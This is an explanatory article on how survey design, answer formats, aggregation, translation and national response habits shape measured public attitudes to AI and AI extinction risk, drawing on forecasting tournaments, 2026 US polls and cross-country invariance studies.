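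Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes another follow-up in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The team removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger isn't sure why. These people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just mean that the risk is very low.

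If respondents mean only "very low", then neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is their real estimate. Both numbers express the same vague belief, and they differ because of how the questionnaire let people answer.

An employee of the institute argued in the comments on the announcement that experts may be less sensitive to the format because many already have a figure in mind, but was surprised by how much the format affected the public. Another commenter replied that even an effect a hundred times smaller than the public's would make a huge difference to experts' estimates. The institute had not tested whether experts are less sensitive by the time of the 2024 interview. The AI researchers' medians in the survey by Grace and colleagues may depend on the format too.

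### What people do with a percentage

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would have to type 0.0001 into a percentage box, and very few people type anything like that. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 5,366 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register answered 18 probability questions, mostly about health. About a third of them (1,801 people) typed their answers into an empty box. Only two of these people used a decimal on the first question, which asked how likely it was to be very cloudy the next day. That question doesn't call for decimals, but they were also very rare on the questions about illness and death.

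If respondents use only whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. They can round down to zero, but they may hesitate to call something as uncertain as extinction impossible. The range from 1 to 99 also anchors answers. On a scale that runs up to 100, 5% looks tiny, and a respondent who wants to express a small risk may choose it without considering that it means 1 in 20.

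Even people who deal with risk professionally may use percentages like this. Karger recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic. When asked whether that meant zero, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

Odds may push people the other way. People judge a risk of "1 in 200" to be larger than the equal risk of "5 in 1,000", according to research summarised by Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023). The "1" may make readers think of one actual victim. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, a respondent who wants to sound unworried has to write a much larger number after "1 in". This explanation is a guess, because the research is about people reading odds rather than choosing them, but it fits the direction of the tournament result.

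### When 50% means "I don't know"

On a percentage scale, answers of 50% can also be hard to interpret. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) had people think aloud while answering open-ended probability questions, and found that many said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty without meaning a number. In later research that Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite, people who answered 50% were more likely than others to explain their answer as "no one can know the chances" or "no idea", and less likely to call it a good estimate.

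Answering 50% out of ignorance distorts the results much more for a question about extinction than for one about tomorrow's weather. That answer is not far off for an event that happens about half the time, but it is far too high for a rare one. If 90 people give extinction a 1% chance and ten people with no idea answer 50%, the average rises from 1% to 5.9%.

The Dutch experiment also tested a remedy by having some respondents click on a line from 0% to 100% instead of typing a number. Exactly 0, 50 or 100 made up 31% of answers in the open box and 5% on the line. Part of this difference arose because the line recorded clicks to two decimal places, so someone aiming at 50 could easily hit 49.73. After the researchers rounded all answers to whole numbers, the shares were 32% in the box and 15% on the line. The share of answers at exactly 50 was 10 points lower on the line than in the box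 before rounding, and 4 points lower after.

The line helped people who were less comfortable with numbers the most, and their answers on it were at least as closely related to their health and behaviour as typed answers. But it did not consistently raise or lower average estimates, and it can't help much with tiny risks. On a line 500 pixels long, each pixel represents 0.2%, which is 2,000 times a one-in-a-million risk.

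Researchers can also explain the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences, told respondents beforehand that 50% means an event is equally likely to happen or not, and 0% means it is certain never to happen. This should discourage people from using 50% for "I don't know", although some may skip the instruction. It also means that people who think an event is possible but extremely unlikely should not answer 0%. In a question about extinction, they would need to know that they could enter decimals.

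### Numbers that change the meaning of words

The numbers on a scale can affect answers even when a question does not ask for a probability. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some saw the points numbered from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to +5. One of the six lowest points was chosen by 34% of those who saw 0 to 10 and 13% of those who saw −5 to +5, although the words and the number of points were the same.

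The likely explanation is that people used the numbers to interpret the words. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it appears beside a 0, but outright failure, which fewer people report, when it appears beside a −5.

Questions about the benefits of AI are open to the same confusion. If the lowest point is labelled "not at all beneficial", respondents may take it to mean that AI will be useless when it is numbered 0, but that AI will do damage when it is numbered −5. Someone who considers AI useless could therefore choose the bottom of a 0–10 scale but the middle of a scale from −5 to +5, so subtracting five from every answer on the first scale doesn't make the answers comparable with those on the second. Changing the numbers only after the interview doesn't cause this problem, because respondents never see the new ones. Brauner and colleagues did this when they converted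 six-point answers to a range from −100 to +100.

### Logarithmic scales and reference risks

A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities more room. Its steps are 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each ten times less likely than the one before. Answers of 1 in 30 and 1 in a million are more than four steps apart on this scale, but almost in the same place on a line from 0% to 100%.

However, the researcher has to decide where the scale ends, and that decision affects the answers. The point halfway along a logarithmic scale from $a$ to $b$ is

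$$\sqrt{ab}$$

On a logarithmic scale from certainty to 1 in 100 million, the middle is 1 in 10,000. If the scale stops at 1 in 10,000, the middle is 1 in 100, so someone who has no idea and clicks the middle gives an answer 100 times higher. People who want to give the lowest possible answer choose the end of the scale wherever it is, much like those who chose the lowest example in the institute's follow-up, and their answer becomes 10,000 times higher.

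In a two-step question, people first answer on an ordinary percentage scale, and only those who answer between 0% and 1% then see an enlarged version of that range. Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that in earlier research this reduced answers of 0% and improved predictions of attitudes and behaviour. Critics argued that a different scale, which enlarged the low range for everyone, drew people towards low answers. The two-step method still misses people who think a risk is tiny but express this as 5%, since they never see the enlarged range.

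Another suggestion, from the discussion under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, is to let people choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The questionnaire could also show respondents what their answers imply. If someone gives a 1% chance of extinction from all biological risks and 0.8% from natural pandemics, it could show that natural pandemics would make up 80% of the biological risk and let the respondent revise either figure. This seems worth trying for AI, because people may be better at comparing risks than at estimating the probability of one.

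Reference risks can also improve estimates, and they do not always lower them. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer.

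That worked partly because stings and lightning both kill a few people in a large population every year, so Rodriguez could reason about which was more common. Human extinction has no comparable risk to reason from, so a respondent may simply pick one of the listed examples. Persoskie and Downs also found no evidence that comparison risks made people's numerical estimates more consistent with their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

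Researchers can test their methods on risks with known frequencies, such as lightning. Karger describes an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about unlikely events have produced more accurate answers than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at the time of the interview. A method that fails on known risks is unlikely to work for extinction, but no one can check whether a method that succeeds on them works for extinction too. For now, the safest approach is probably to give random parts of the sample different scales and publish all the results, so that readers can see how much the answers depend on the scale.

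### The mean and the median

A survey's headline figure also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Suppose that nine people put the chance of extinction at one in a million and a tenth person answers 50%. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.000001 + 0.5}{10} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. The median, the answer in the middle when all ten are put in order, is one in a million. A journalist could write that people see a 5% risk, although nobody in the group gave an answer anywhere near 5%, and the whole result depends on one person who may have meant "I don't know".

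The median therefore describes a typical respondent better, but it can hide a large minority. If four of the ten people put the chance of human extinction at 50%, the median would still be one in a million. The answer format can also change the median, as it did in the tournament survey, where the 5% and the 1 in 15 million were both medians.

Some researchers use the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ answers and takes the $n$th root. For the ten people in the first example, it is about 1 in 270,000. The geometric mean limits the influence of one very high answer, but one very low answer can distort it badly, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. If one of the nine cautious people answered one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would fall by a factor of eight, while the ordinary mean would hardly change.

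*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, reports that some participants gave a risk of exactly zero in each of four categories, and that most of these forecasts came from superforecasters. It excludes the zeros because, it argues, nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will not go extinct, though it suggests that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. Excluding them is reasonable, but it removes the most confident sceptics and raises the average.

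Someone who wants to estimate the overall risk and considers each respondent equally likely to be right has good reason to use the mean, provided the 50% answers are sincere. Publishing the share of people who answered zero, less than 1%, 1% to 10%, and so on is a more informative way to describe public opinion. Readers can then see whether a 5% average comes from many moderate answers or a few extreme ones.

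### Where to draw the line between worried and unworried

Many pollsters offer verbal categories instead of numbers. In an online poll for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that another 15% saw a small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% gave no answer.

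Nothing in these results determines which people count as believing in the danger:

| Answers counted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Any risk, including a small one | 78% |

All four figures are correct. The Express Tribune drew the line at "moderate" and described 63% as about two-thirds. Sputnik emphasised the 78%, which includes people who may consider the risk negligible. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also used the 63%, but the question was about risk, and a person can see a moderate risk without feeling terrified.

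Where the line is drawn on the answer scale can also create or remove a difference between groups. Among people who voted in the 2024 US presidential election, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. But Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

The categories are vague. In the week of the poll, two Anthropic employees publicly put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 10%. A respondent who agreed with them could reasonably have chosen "small", because 10% is far below half, or "significant", because a 10% chance of everyone dying is appalling. "Significant risk" can describe either how likely something is or how much it matters. The scale also has no option between "significant" and "almost certain", so a person who thinks disaster is likely but far from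 certain has no obvious answer to choose.

Numerical answers are more precise than verbal ones, which can be useful. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who found with colleagues that using words, or scales with too few categories, makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate. The loss was especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But those forecasters were skilled, and their figures contained information that would have been lost in words. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite studies in which verbal probability scales predicted people's behaviour and outcomes as well as numerical ones did. A general poll may therefore lose little by using words, as long as the pollster publishes every category and nobody later converts "moderate" into a percentage.

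### Middle options

"Moderate" was the middle of Politico's five options and the most popular answer. It probably attracted some people with no firm view as well as people who considered the risk moderate. Counting everyone who chose it as worried raises the worried share from 37% to 63%, so the headline claim that a majority is worried depends on the option whose meaning is least clear.

Leaving out a middle option forces undecided people to take a side. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared questions with and without a middle option by giving each version to part of a sample. Offering the option often raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points or more, but usually changed the balance between the other answers very little. Suppose 60% of people say they are concerned about AI and 40% say they are not when those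 are the only options. If a middle option draws a fifth of each group, 48% are concerned, 32% are unconcerned and 20% are in between. Concerned people still outnumber unconcerned people by three to two, but they are no longer a majority.

Two polls from September 2026 suggest how the choice of options can affect answers to policy questions. Politico let respondents say either that AI was good enough and development should pause, or that development should continue; 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac University offered four options for the pace of development; 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who would choose a pause over continuing probably prefer slowing down to both. The polls' wording and samples also differed, so the options may not explain all of the 18-point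 gap in support for stopping, but it would be a mistake to report the gap as a collapse in support during September.

Pollsters should include a middle option when it describes a real position, such as slowing down. A vague option such as "neither agree nor disagree" is less useful unless pollsters follow up by asking whether the person is neutral or undecided.

### "Don't know"

Polls can also appear to differ because one has more people who give no answer. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University's, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. But 15% of Politico's respondents did not answer, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among people who did answer, the figures are 74.1% for Politico and 74.5% for Quinnipiac. The match is partly luck, because the questions were different, but it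 shows that a ten-point gap between polls may not reflect any difference in how worried people are.

People may also find some questions easier than others. In the same Quinnipiac University poll, 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 12% had none on whether they worried more about people using AI or about AI agents acting alone. Almost everybody can say how concerned they feel, but weighing good against harm takes more thought. Comparing "don't know" rates across questions is therefore a poor way to compare how informed people are.

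Whether to offer an explicit "don't know" option is a matter of judgement. If it is left out, people who have never considered human extinction have to invent an answer, and on a percentage scale many of them may choose 50. Including it lets people who have a view avoid the effort of working out an answer. For numerical questions about extinction, leaving it out seems worse, because a few invented answers of 50% can dominate the mean. Researchers can limit avoidance by asking people who choose "don't know" for their best guess and reporting those answers separately.

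### The pull towards agreement

Agree–disagree questions are popular because pollsters can put almost any claim into the same format. But some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. They may want to be polite, assume that the researcher has a reason for making the claim, or find agreeing easier than looking for objections.

Schuman and Presser showed that some people will agree with either of two opposite statements. They gave each statement to a random part of the same sample. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States, and about 57% of the other agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Since the groups should have held similar opinions, the two figures should have added up to no more than about 100%. The extra 17 points came from people who would have agreed with either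 statement.

If the pull is equally strong in both directions, researchers can correct for it by averaging the share who agree with a statement, $A$, and the share who disagree with its opposite, $1 - B$:

$$\frac{A + (1 - B)}{2}$$

For the view that individuals are more to blame, this gives $(60 + 43)/2$, or about 52%, instead of 60%.

The Swiss survey had no opposite version of its statement about AI superior to humans. If the tendency to agree was as strong as in the American example, the 45% agreement figure would be about eight points too high. The tendency may have been weaker, because respondents could also say that they did not know, and because they answered online without an interviewer to please. Finding out would require giving half the sample a statement that such AI will never exist.

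When "agree or disagree" is replaced with "support or oppose", people are still reacting to a single claim put forward by someone else, and the positive answer is still the easy one. Rethink Priorities tried both wordings with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and got almost the same result. A better test would ask people to choose between two complete positions, for example that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority or that governments should focus on the harm AI is already causing. The order should be random, since some people choose whichever option comes first.

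Pollsters can often replace the statement with a direct question, such as "How likely is it, if at all, that AI will surpass people at most tasks?", with answers from "not at all likely" to "very likely". Respondents then have no claim to agree with. This is especially useful in international surveys, because the tendency to agree is stronger in some countries than in others.

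## Translation, habits of answering and whether a scale measures the same thing

Kelley and colleagues note that much of the early research on public attitudes to AI took place in Western, English-speaking countries. Pollsters elsewhere therefore often translate questions from English, and a translation can change a question in ways readers can't detect from the published percentages. People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Both problems can make two countries with the same opinions look different, or hide a real difference.

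### Words that don't match

YouGov asks Americans how "concerned" they are that AI will end the human race. A French translator can't use *concerné*, which means affected or involved, and might choose *inquiet*. That is closer to "worried" or "anxious", while English speakers also say they are concerned about problems that don't make them anxious. If French respondents then reported less concern than Americans, the stronger word might be the only reason.

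Words for probability are also hard to translate. A natural German version of "somewhat likely" is *eher wahrscheinlich*, literally "rather likely", which a reader can take to mean more likely than not. A person who puts the chance of some event at 20% could call it "somewhat likely" in English and *eher unwahrscheinlich* ("rather unlikely") in German. "Extinction" can be translated as *Aussterben*, which describes a species dying out, or *Auslöschung*, which suggests that someone or something wipes people out. In the 2018 US experiment, "go extinct" and "be wiped out" produced similar estimates, but the German words might not.

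The term "artificial intelligence" usually has a literal equivalent in other languages, so the risk is more that people associate it with different things. Someone who knows the term from a homework chatbot may be judging something different from someone who knows it from news about facial recognition. How much any of these choices would change a percentage is an open question.

*Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, published by the translation company cApStAn, describes a mistake in a survey on another subject. The survey asked how successful the police are at catching people who commit house burglaries, and the literal Slovak translation left out burglaries in flats. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem found while preparing a survey about AI. The survey was meant to ask people to write down a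 story they had heard about AI's benefits or risks, but in Japanese "story" could suggest either a factual event or a rumour.

Tahaei and colleagues avoided translation in their pilot survey by using English everywhere. They recruited 282 people in Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the UK and the US through Prolific, all registered there as fluent in English, though some answered in other languages anyway. Using one language keeps the wording identical but excludes most Chileans, and the researchers call this choice "exclusionary by design". The Chileans who remain may also understand "risk" or "trustworthy" differently from native English speakers.

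### Back-translation and team translation

The traditional way to check a translation is back-translation, which appeals to researchers largely because they don't need to know the language they are translating into. One translator puts the English questionnaire into, say, Polish, a second puts the Polish back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts.

That is also its main weakness, because they check a text that no respondent will read. The Slovak mistake would have passed, since the literal translation goes back into English as "house burglaries". A skilled second translator may also guess what a clumsy Polish phrase was supposed to mean and write good English, which hides the clumsiness. The check can also raise false alarms. If a translator rewords a question because the literal version would push people towards a socially acceptable answer, the back-translation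 will differ from the original even though the translator was right. As cApStAn points out, literal translations tend to score well, even though they often work badly.

The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a handbook for international surveys, recommend team translation and consider back-translation out of line with current research. One widely used version of the team approach is TRAPD, which Behr (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, breaks down into five steps:

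- **Translation:** two translators work independently.
- **Review:** a reviewer meets them to reconcile the two versions.
- **Adjudication:** someone makes the final decisions.
- **Pretest:** members of the target population try out the questionnaire.
- **Documentation:** the team records its choices and problems.

With two drafts, one translator might suggest *besorgt* for "concerned" and the other *beunruhigt*, and the team can discuss which is as mild as the English. According to Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), team approaches produce the most options and the most balanced criticism of each version. They also cost more, and a team whose members all come from universities might agree on a word that other people find strange and learn this only from the pretest.

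Few studies have directly compared the two methods. Behr and Hanke (2019) described a lack of data on translation processes when they presented the design of an experiment in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*. *Assessing the use of back translation* drew on records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey and had additional people repeat the comparison between the back-translations and the original. Its subtitle refers to "the shortcomings of back translation as a quality testing method". Researchers can still use a back-translation to catch gross errors such as a missing "not", but a good match doesn't prove that the questions are equivalent.

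### Swapping "AI" and "robots"

Before comparing Americans with Europeans, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the choice of term affected people's answers. In 2017, the Eurobarometer had asked people in the European Union whether they agreed that "robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management". According to *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their GovAI report, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned their 2,000 US respondents to a statement about "AI and robots", "AI" or "robots". They used the same answer options as the Eurobarometer.

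The choice of term made no detectable difference. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to +2 (totally agree), the "AI" group averaged 1.49, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. The average was 0.03 lower in the "AI and robots" group and 0.09 lower in the "robots" group. The margins of error for these differences are roughly 0.1, so a large effect is very unlikely. Zhang and Dafoe therefore combined the three groups and found that 82% of Americans agreed, compared with 88% of people in the EU.

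Even that six-point gap probably reflects how many people answered "don't know" (12% of Americans, compared with 5% in the EU) rather than a difference of opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places.

The choice between "AI" and "robots" may still matter in other questions. Only 6% of Americans disagreed with the statement that the technology requires careful management, and most people would probably say the same of almost any powerful technology. In another experiment in the same survey, respondents were asked which of ten applications use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, and their answers differed significantly by term for nine of the ten. The words meant different things to them, but the statement about management was too easy to accept for this to show. Answers to a question on whether AI or robots could end humanity might depend more on the term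 used. The experiment on the management statement was also entirely in English, so it can't show whether the Polish or Greek versions of the Eurobarometer statement matched the original.

Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Survey Results*, repeated the question with 13,350 people in the US and ten European countries, using only the term "AI". They found that 91% of Americans and 92% of Europeans agreed. They admit that the wording encourages people to agree, but argue that the trend is still informative because unchanged wording should have the same effect each time. This is a good argument, though part of the eight-point US rise since 2018 could come from a six-point fall in "don't know" answers. The rise in the share of Americans who "totally agree", from 52% to 71%, is harder to explain this way. In Europe, the earlier question had asked about both robots and AI,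 and the evidence that dropping robots didn't matter comes from Americans.

### National habits of answering

A response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way, regardless of the question. Some people tend to agree, some choose the ends of the scale, and others prefer the middle. If a habit is more common in one country than another, it affects comparisons between them.

Researchers measure these habits by counting answers across many questions on unrelated subjects. Hardly anyone has extreme opinions about everything, so a person who chooses the end of the scale for most of 50 such questions probably does so out of habit. A 1995 study by Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared how high school students used seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the US, and the American students chose the ends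 most often. These differences were too small to change the study's comparisons of average answers.

The European answers on careful management show how much can depend on the ends of a scale. GovAI's appendix lists them by country, including these five:

| Country, 2017 | Totally agree | Tend to agree | Agree in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 74% | 22% | 96% |
| Sweden | 75% | 18% | 93% |
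| Estonia | 51% | 39% | 90% |
| Slovakia | 46% | 44% | 90% |
| Poland | 42% | 44% | 86% |

The share of people who agree differs by only three points between Sweden and Slovakia, but the share who "totally agree" differs by 29. Swedes may care more about the careful management of AI. They may also be more willing to choose the ends of a scale, or the Slovak phrase for "totally agree" may sound more absolute than the Swedish one. A single question isn't enough to separate these explanations, but counting everyone who agrees makes the comparison less dependent on them.

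In a country where people agree readily, respondents will look enthusiastic if pollsters ask whether AI will improve their lives and fearful if pollsters ask whether it will endanger them. A preference for the ends of the scale raises the share who say they are "very concerned" more than the share who say they are concerned at all. A preference for the middle makes both optimists and pessimists look more moderate than they are, so it can hide a real gap between two countries that lean in opposite directions.

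### What has to be equal before countries can be compared

Researchers describe these problems with a simple model of how a person's attitude turns into an answer:

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{attitude} + \text{error}$$

The attitude, such as how favourable someone is to AI, is what researchers want to know but can't observe. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, where zero is usually the average attitude in one of the groups. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word or a bad mood.

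A translation that makes a statement easier to accept and a habit of agreeing with statements both raise the intercept. A confusing translation lowers the loading because answers depend less on the attitude. A habit of choosing the ends of the scale tends to raise the loading because small differences in attitude then produce large differences in answers.

Measurement invariance means that a set of items measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers usually test for it in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

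| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Whether the attitude has the same broad structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the attitude is related to age, education or other attitudes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average attitudes |

Most headlines about national differences need the third level. Suppose people in countries A and B are equally favourable to AI, with an average attitude of zero in both. They rate the statement "AI will improve my life" from 1 to 10, and the loading is 1.5 in both countries. The intercept is 5.0 in country A and 5.8 in country B, where the translated verb is closer to "help with" than to "improve". The average answers are

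$$\text{A: } 5.0 + 1.5 \times 0 = 5.0 \qquad \text{B: } 5.8 + 1.5 \times 0 = 5.8$$

A journalist would report that people in country B like AI more. With 1,000 respondents in each country and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 2.4), the margin of error for the difference is about 0.2, so the false gap of 0.8 would look very reliable.

Unequal intercepts can also hide a real gap. If the average attitude in country B is half a unit less favourable, the average answer there is $5.8 + 1.5 \times (-0.5) = 5.05$, and the two countries look almost the same.

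Researchers can still compare the gap between two groups in one country with the same gap in the other. If graduates in both countries are 0.4 units more favourable than other people, their answers will be $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ points higher in both countries, because the intercept is the same for everyone within a country and cancels out. Researchers could report that education makes the same difference in both places, even though they couldn't say which country is more favourable.

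### Poland, the UK and the US

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025), in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale*, tested such a comparison. They used the AIAS-4, four statements about AI that people rate from 1 to 10, with samples of 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the US. The British and American answers came from the study that introduced the scale. For the Polish version, two people translated the statements independently, and the team agreed on the best wording and chose not to back-translate it.

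They then fitted the model to all three countries at once and added restrictions one at a time. After each one, they checked how much worse the model matched the answers, mainly with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect match. By a common convention, a fall of more than 0.010 means the new restriction is wrong. They also used RMSEA, which increases as the match gets worse and should rise by no more than 0.015.

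The same structure fitted all three countries, with a CFI of 1.000. Making all the loadings equal barely changed the CFI but raised the RMSEA by 0.031, twice the limit. Letting the fourth statement's loading differ between countries solved this problem, so the other loadings could be treated as equal. Making the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by 0.025 and raised the RMSEA by 0.060. Talik and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid comparing general attitudes to AI between these countries.

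The last step, which tested for equal intercepts, may have been too strict. Such a test should let the countries' average attitudes differ, because a real difference in attitude doesn't mean that the scale is faulty. With four statements and three countries, equal intercepts add eight restrictions, and letting two of the average attitudes vary removes two, leaving six. The published figures show eight more restrictions than in the model with equal loadings, which suggests that the equal-intercepts model also forced the average attitudes to be the same. If so, some of the poor fit could come from real differences of opinion.

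The average answers still give good reason to doubt that the intercepts are equal:

| Statement | Poland | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI technology in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI technology is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Poles scored higher than Britons on the statements about life and humanity but lower on those about work and future use. A difference in general attitude can't produce this pattern, because the more favourable country should score higher on every statement. The overall averages, 5.46 for Poland and 5.48 for the UK, don't show these differences. A scale with only the life and humanity statements would have shown Poles as more favourable, and one with only the other two would have shown the opposite.

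Americans scored higher than respondents in both other countries on all four statements, by between 0.44 and 1.31 points. Either a more favourable attitude or a habit of choosing higher numbers could produce this pattern.

Translation may explain some of the Polish results. The English scale uses "improve" for both life and work, while the Polish one uses *poprawi* ("make better") for life and *usprawni* ("make more efficient") for work. The fourth Polish statement combines two phrasings, that AI is positive for humanity and that it brings humanity benefits. Talik and colleagues attribute this statement's odd results to its subject, since the other three are about the respondent's own life, and suggest measuring personal and general attitudes separately. That is plausible, but the double wording could also have contributed. A test of only the UK and the US, which used the same English text,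 would help show how much of the problem comes from translation.

### Studies in 12 and 35 countries

A larger study did pass the test, though narrowly. Oksanen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, asked people in 12 countries on six continents how far they agreed with five statements about their ability to learn to use new AI technologies. The cross-country test covered 13,796 people. The CFI was 0.989 for the basic structure, 0.988 with equal loadings and 0.979 with equal intercepts. The drop at the last step was 0.009, and the limit is 0.010.

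The other index, RMSEA, was less reassuring. It should usually be no higher than 0.06. Oksanen and colleagues used a more lenient limit of 0.10, which some methodologists recommend when there are many groups, but the basic structure still exceeded it, at 0.109. They consider this acceptable given the large sample and their method of estimation. The limits are conventions, and 0.109 would have met a slightly higher one. Five samples within Finland met the stricter requirement that the errors also be equal in size, which suggests that the scale works more consistently within one country than across several.

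The scores, which could range from 5 to 35, averaged 19.3 in Japan and 28.7 in Brazil. Even if the intercepts are equal, that gap may not be entirely due to differences in confidence. All five statements begin "I'm confident in my ability", so a person who tends to agree with statements will score high on all of them. If a national habit raises the answers to every statement by a similar amount, it appears in the model as a higher average attitude. The test can detect only distortions that affect some statements more than others. Adding statements worded in the opposite direction, such as "I would struggle to learn how to use new AI technologies", would help.

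Translation can't explain all the differences. Australians, Irish people, Americans and South Africans all answered in English, but their averages were 21.8, 21.7, 23.2 and 28.1. South Africans may be more confident or may agree more readily, and the South African sample leaned towards educated people with good access to technology. The study measures only people's confidence in learning to use AI. Someone can be confident of learning to use a chatbot and still think AI will do great harm, so these results don't show that surveys can compare hopes and fears about AI across the same 12 countries.

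Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that they would use an AI companion for day-to-day tasks, talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, let an AI teacher teach their child and let an AI doctor diagnose them. A model that explained all four answers by one general willingness to use AI fitted well, with a CFI of 0.962. But the researchers fitted it to the combined sample and report no test of whether the loadings or intercepts were equal across countries, so the result doesn't show that the same model would fit in each country.

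After Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for gender, trust in online information, optimism and other personal characteristics, the most and least willing countries were still almost 30 percentage points apart. They suggest explanations such as trust in institutions and how strictly a society enforces its norms. National habits of agreeing could produce the same kind of gap, since all four statements involve agreeing to something. The researchers say the survey's design and weighting were not suited to comparing countries.

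Their ranking of the four roles is more reliable. On average across the countries, 76% would accept an AI companion, 61% a mental health adviser, 50% a teacher and 45% a doctor. A habit of agreeing should affect all four answers in a country, so it can't easily explain why the companion came first. The wording might explain it, because "support me in day-to-day tasks" could describe a calendar app as well as an artificial friend.

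Many studies don't test for invariance. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports a large difference, nearly 0.8 standard deviations, between German and Serbian participants in positive attitudes to AI, but warns that nobody had checked whether the scale worked the same way in both countries. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of attitudes to AI in 24 country samples, checks whether enough people in each country answered the questions, and acknowledges that this doesn't show that the questions worked the same way in every language. Readers can easily miss these warnings when a ranking of countries appears in the news.

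Translated scales sometimes need changes. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) gave a Japanese version of Schepman and Rodway's scale of general attitudes to AI to 3,689 people, and had to remove one statement that was only weakly related to the rest. Researchers comparing Japan with another country would have to drop that statement there too. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, a review of such scales, found that even scales that all had three dimensions could measure markedly different things, depending on the theory behind them.

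### Why a single question about extinction can't be tested

All these tests need several items, but most polls ask only one question about extinction. Suppose pollsters in two countries ask how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, and the average answers differ. If the loading is the same in both countries, then

$$\text{gap in answers} = \text{gap in intercepts} + \text{loading} \times \text{gap in attitudes}$$

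The pollsters know only the gap in answers. A gap of half a point could come from a stronger word for "concerned", from a difference in concern, or from both. Interviewing more people would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each cause.

A second item would show whether the gap between the countries is similar for another wording, but if the two gaps differed, researchers couldn't tell which item was the problem. With four items, they can estimate the loadings from how the answers vary together and check whether one item stands out. They still have to assume that some items work the same way in both countries, because four gaps in average answers aren't enough to estimate four gaps in intercepts and a gap in attitudes.

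A single question is still useful for other comparisons. If the wording and the habits of answering stay the same, pollsters can compare a country with itself over time, or compare the trends in two countries. They can also compare groups within a country if the groups use the scale in the same way, though graduates and other people, for example, may differ in how readily they agree.

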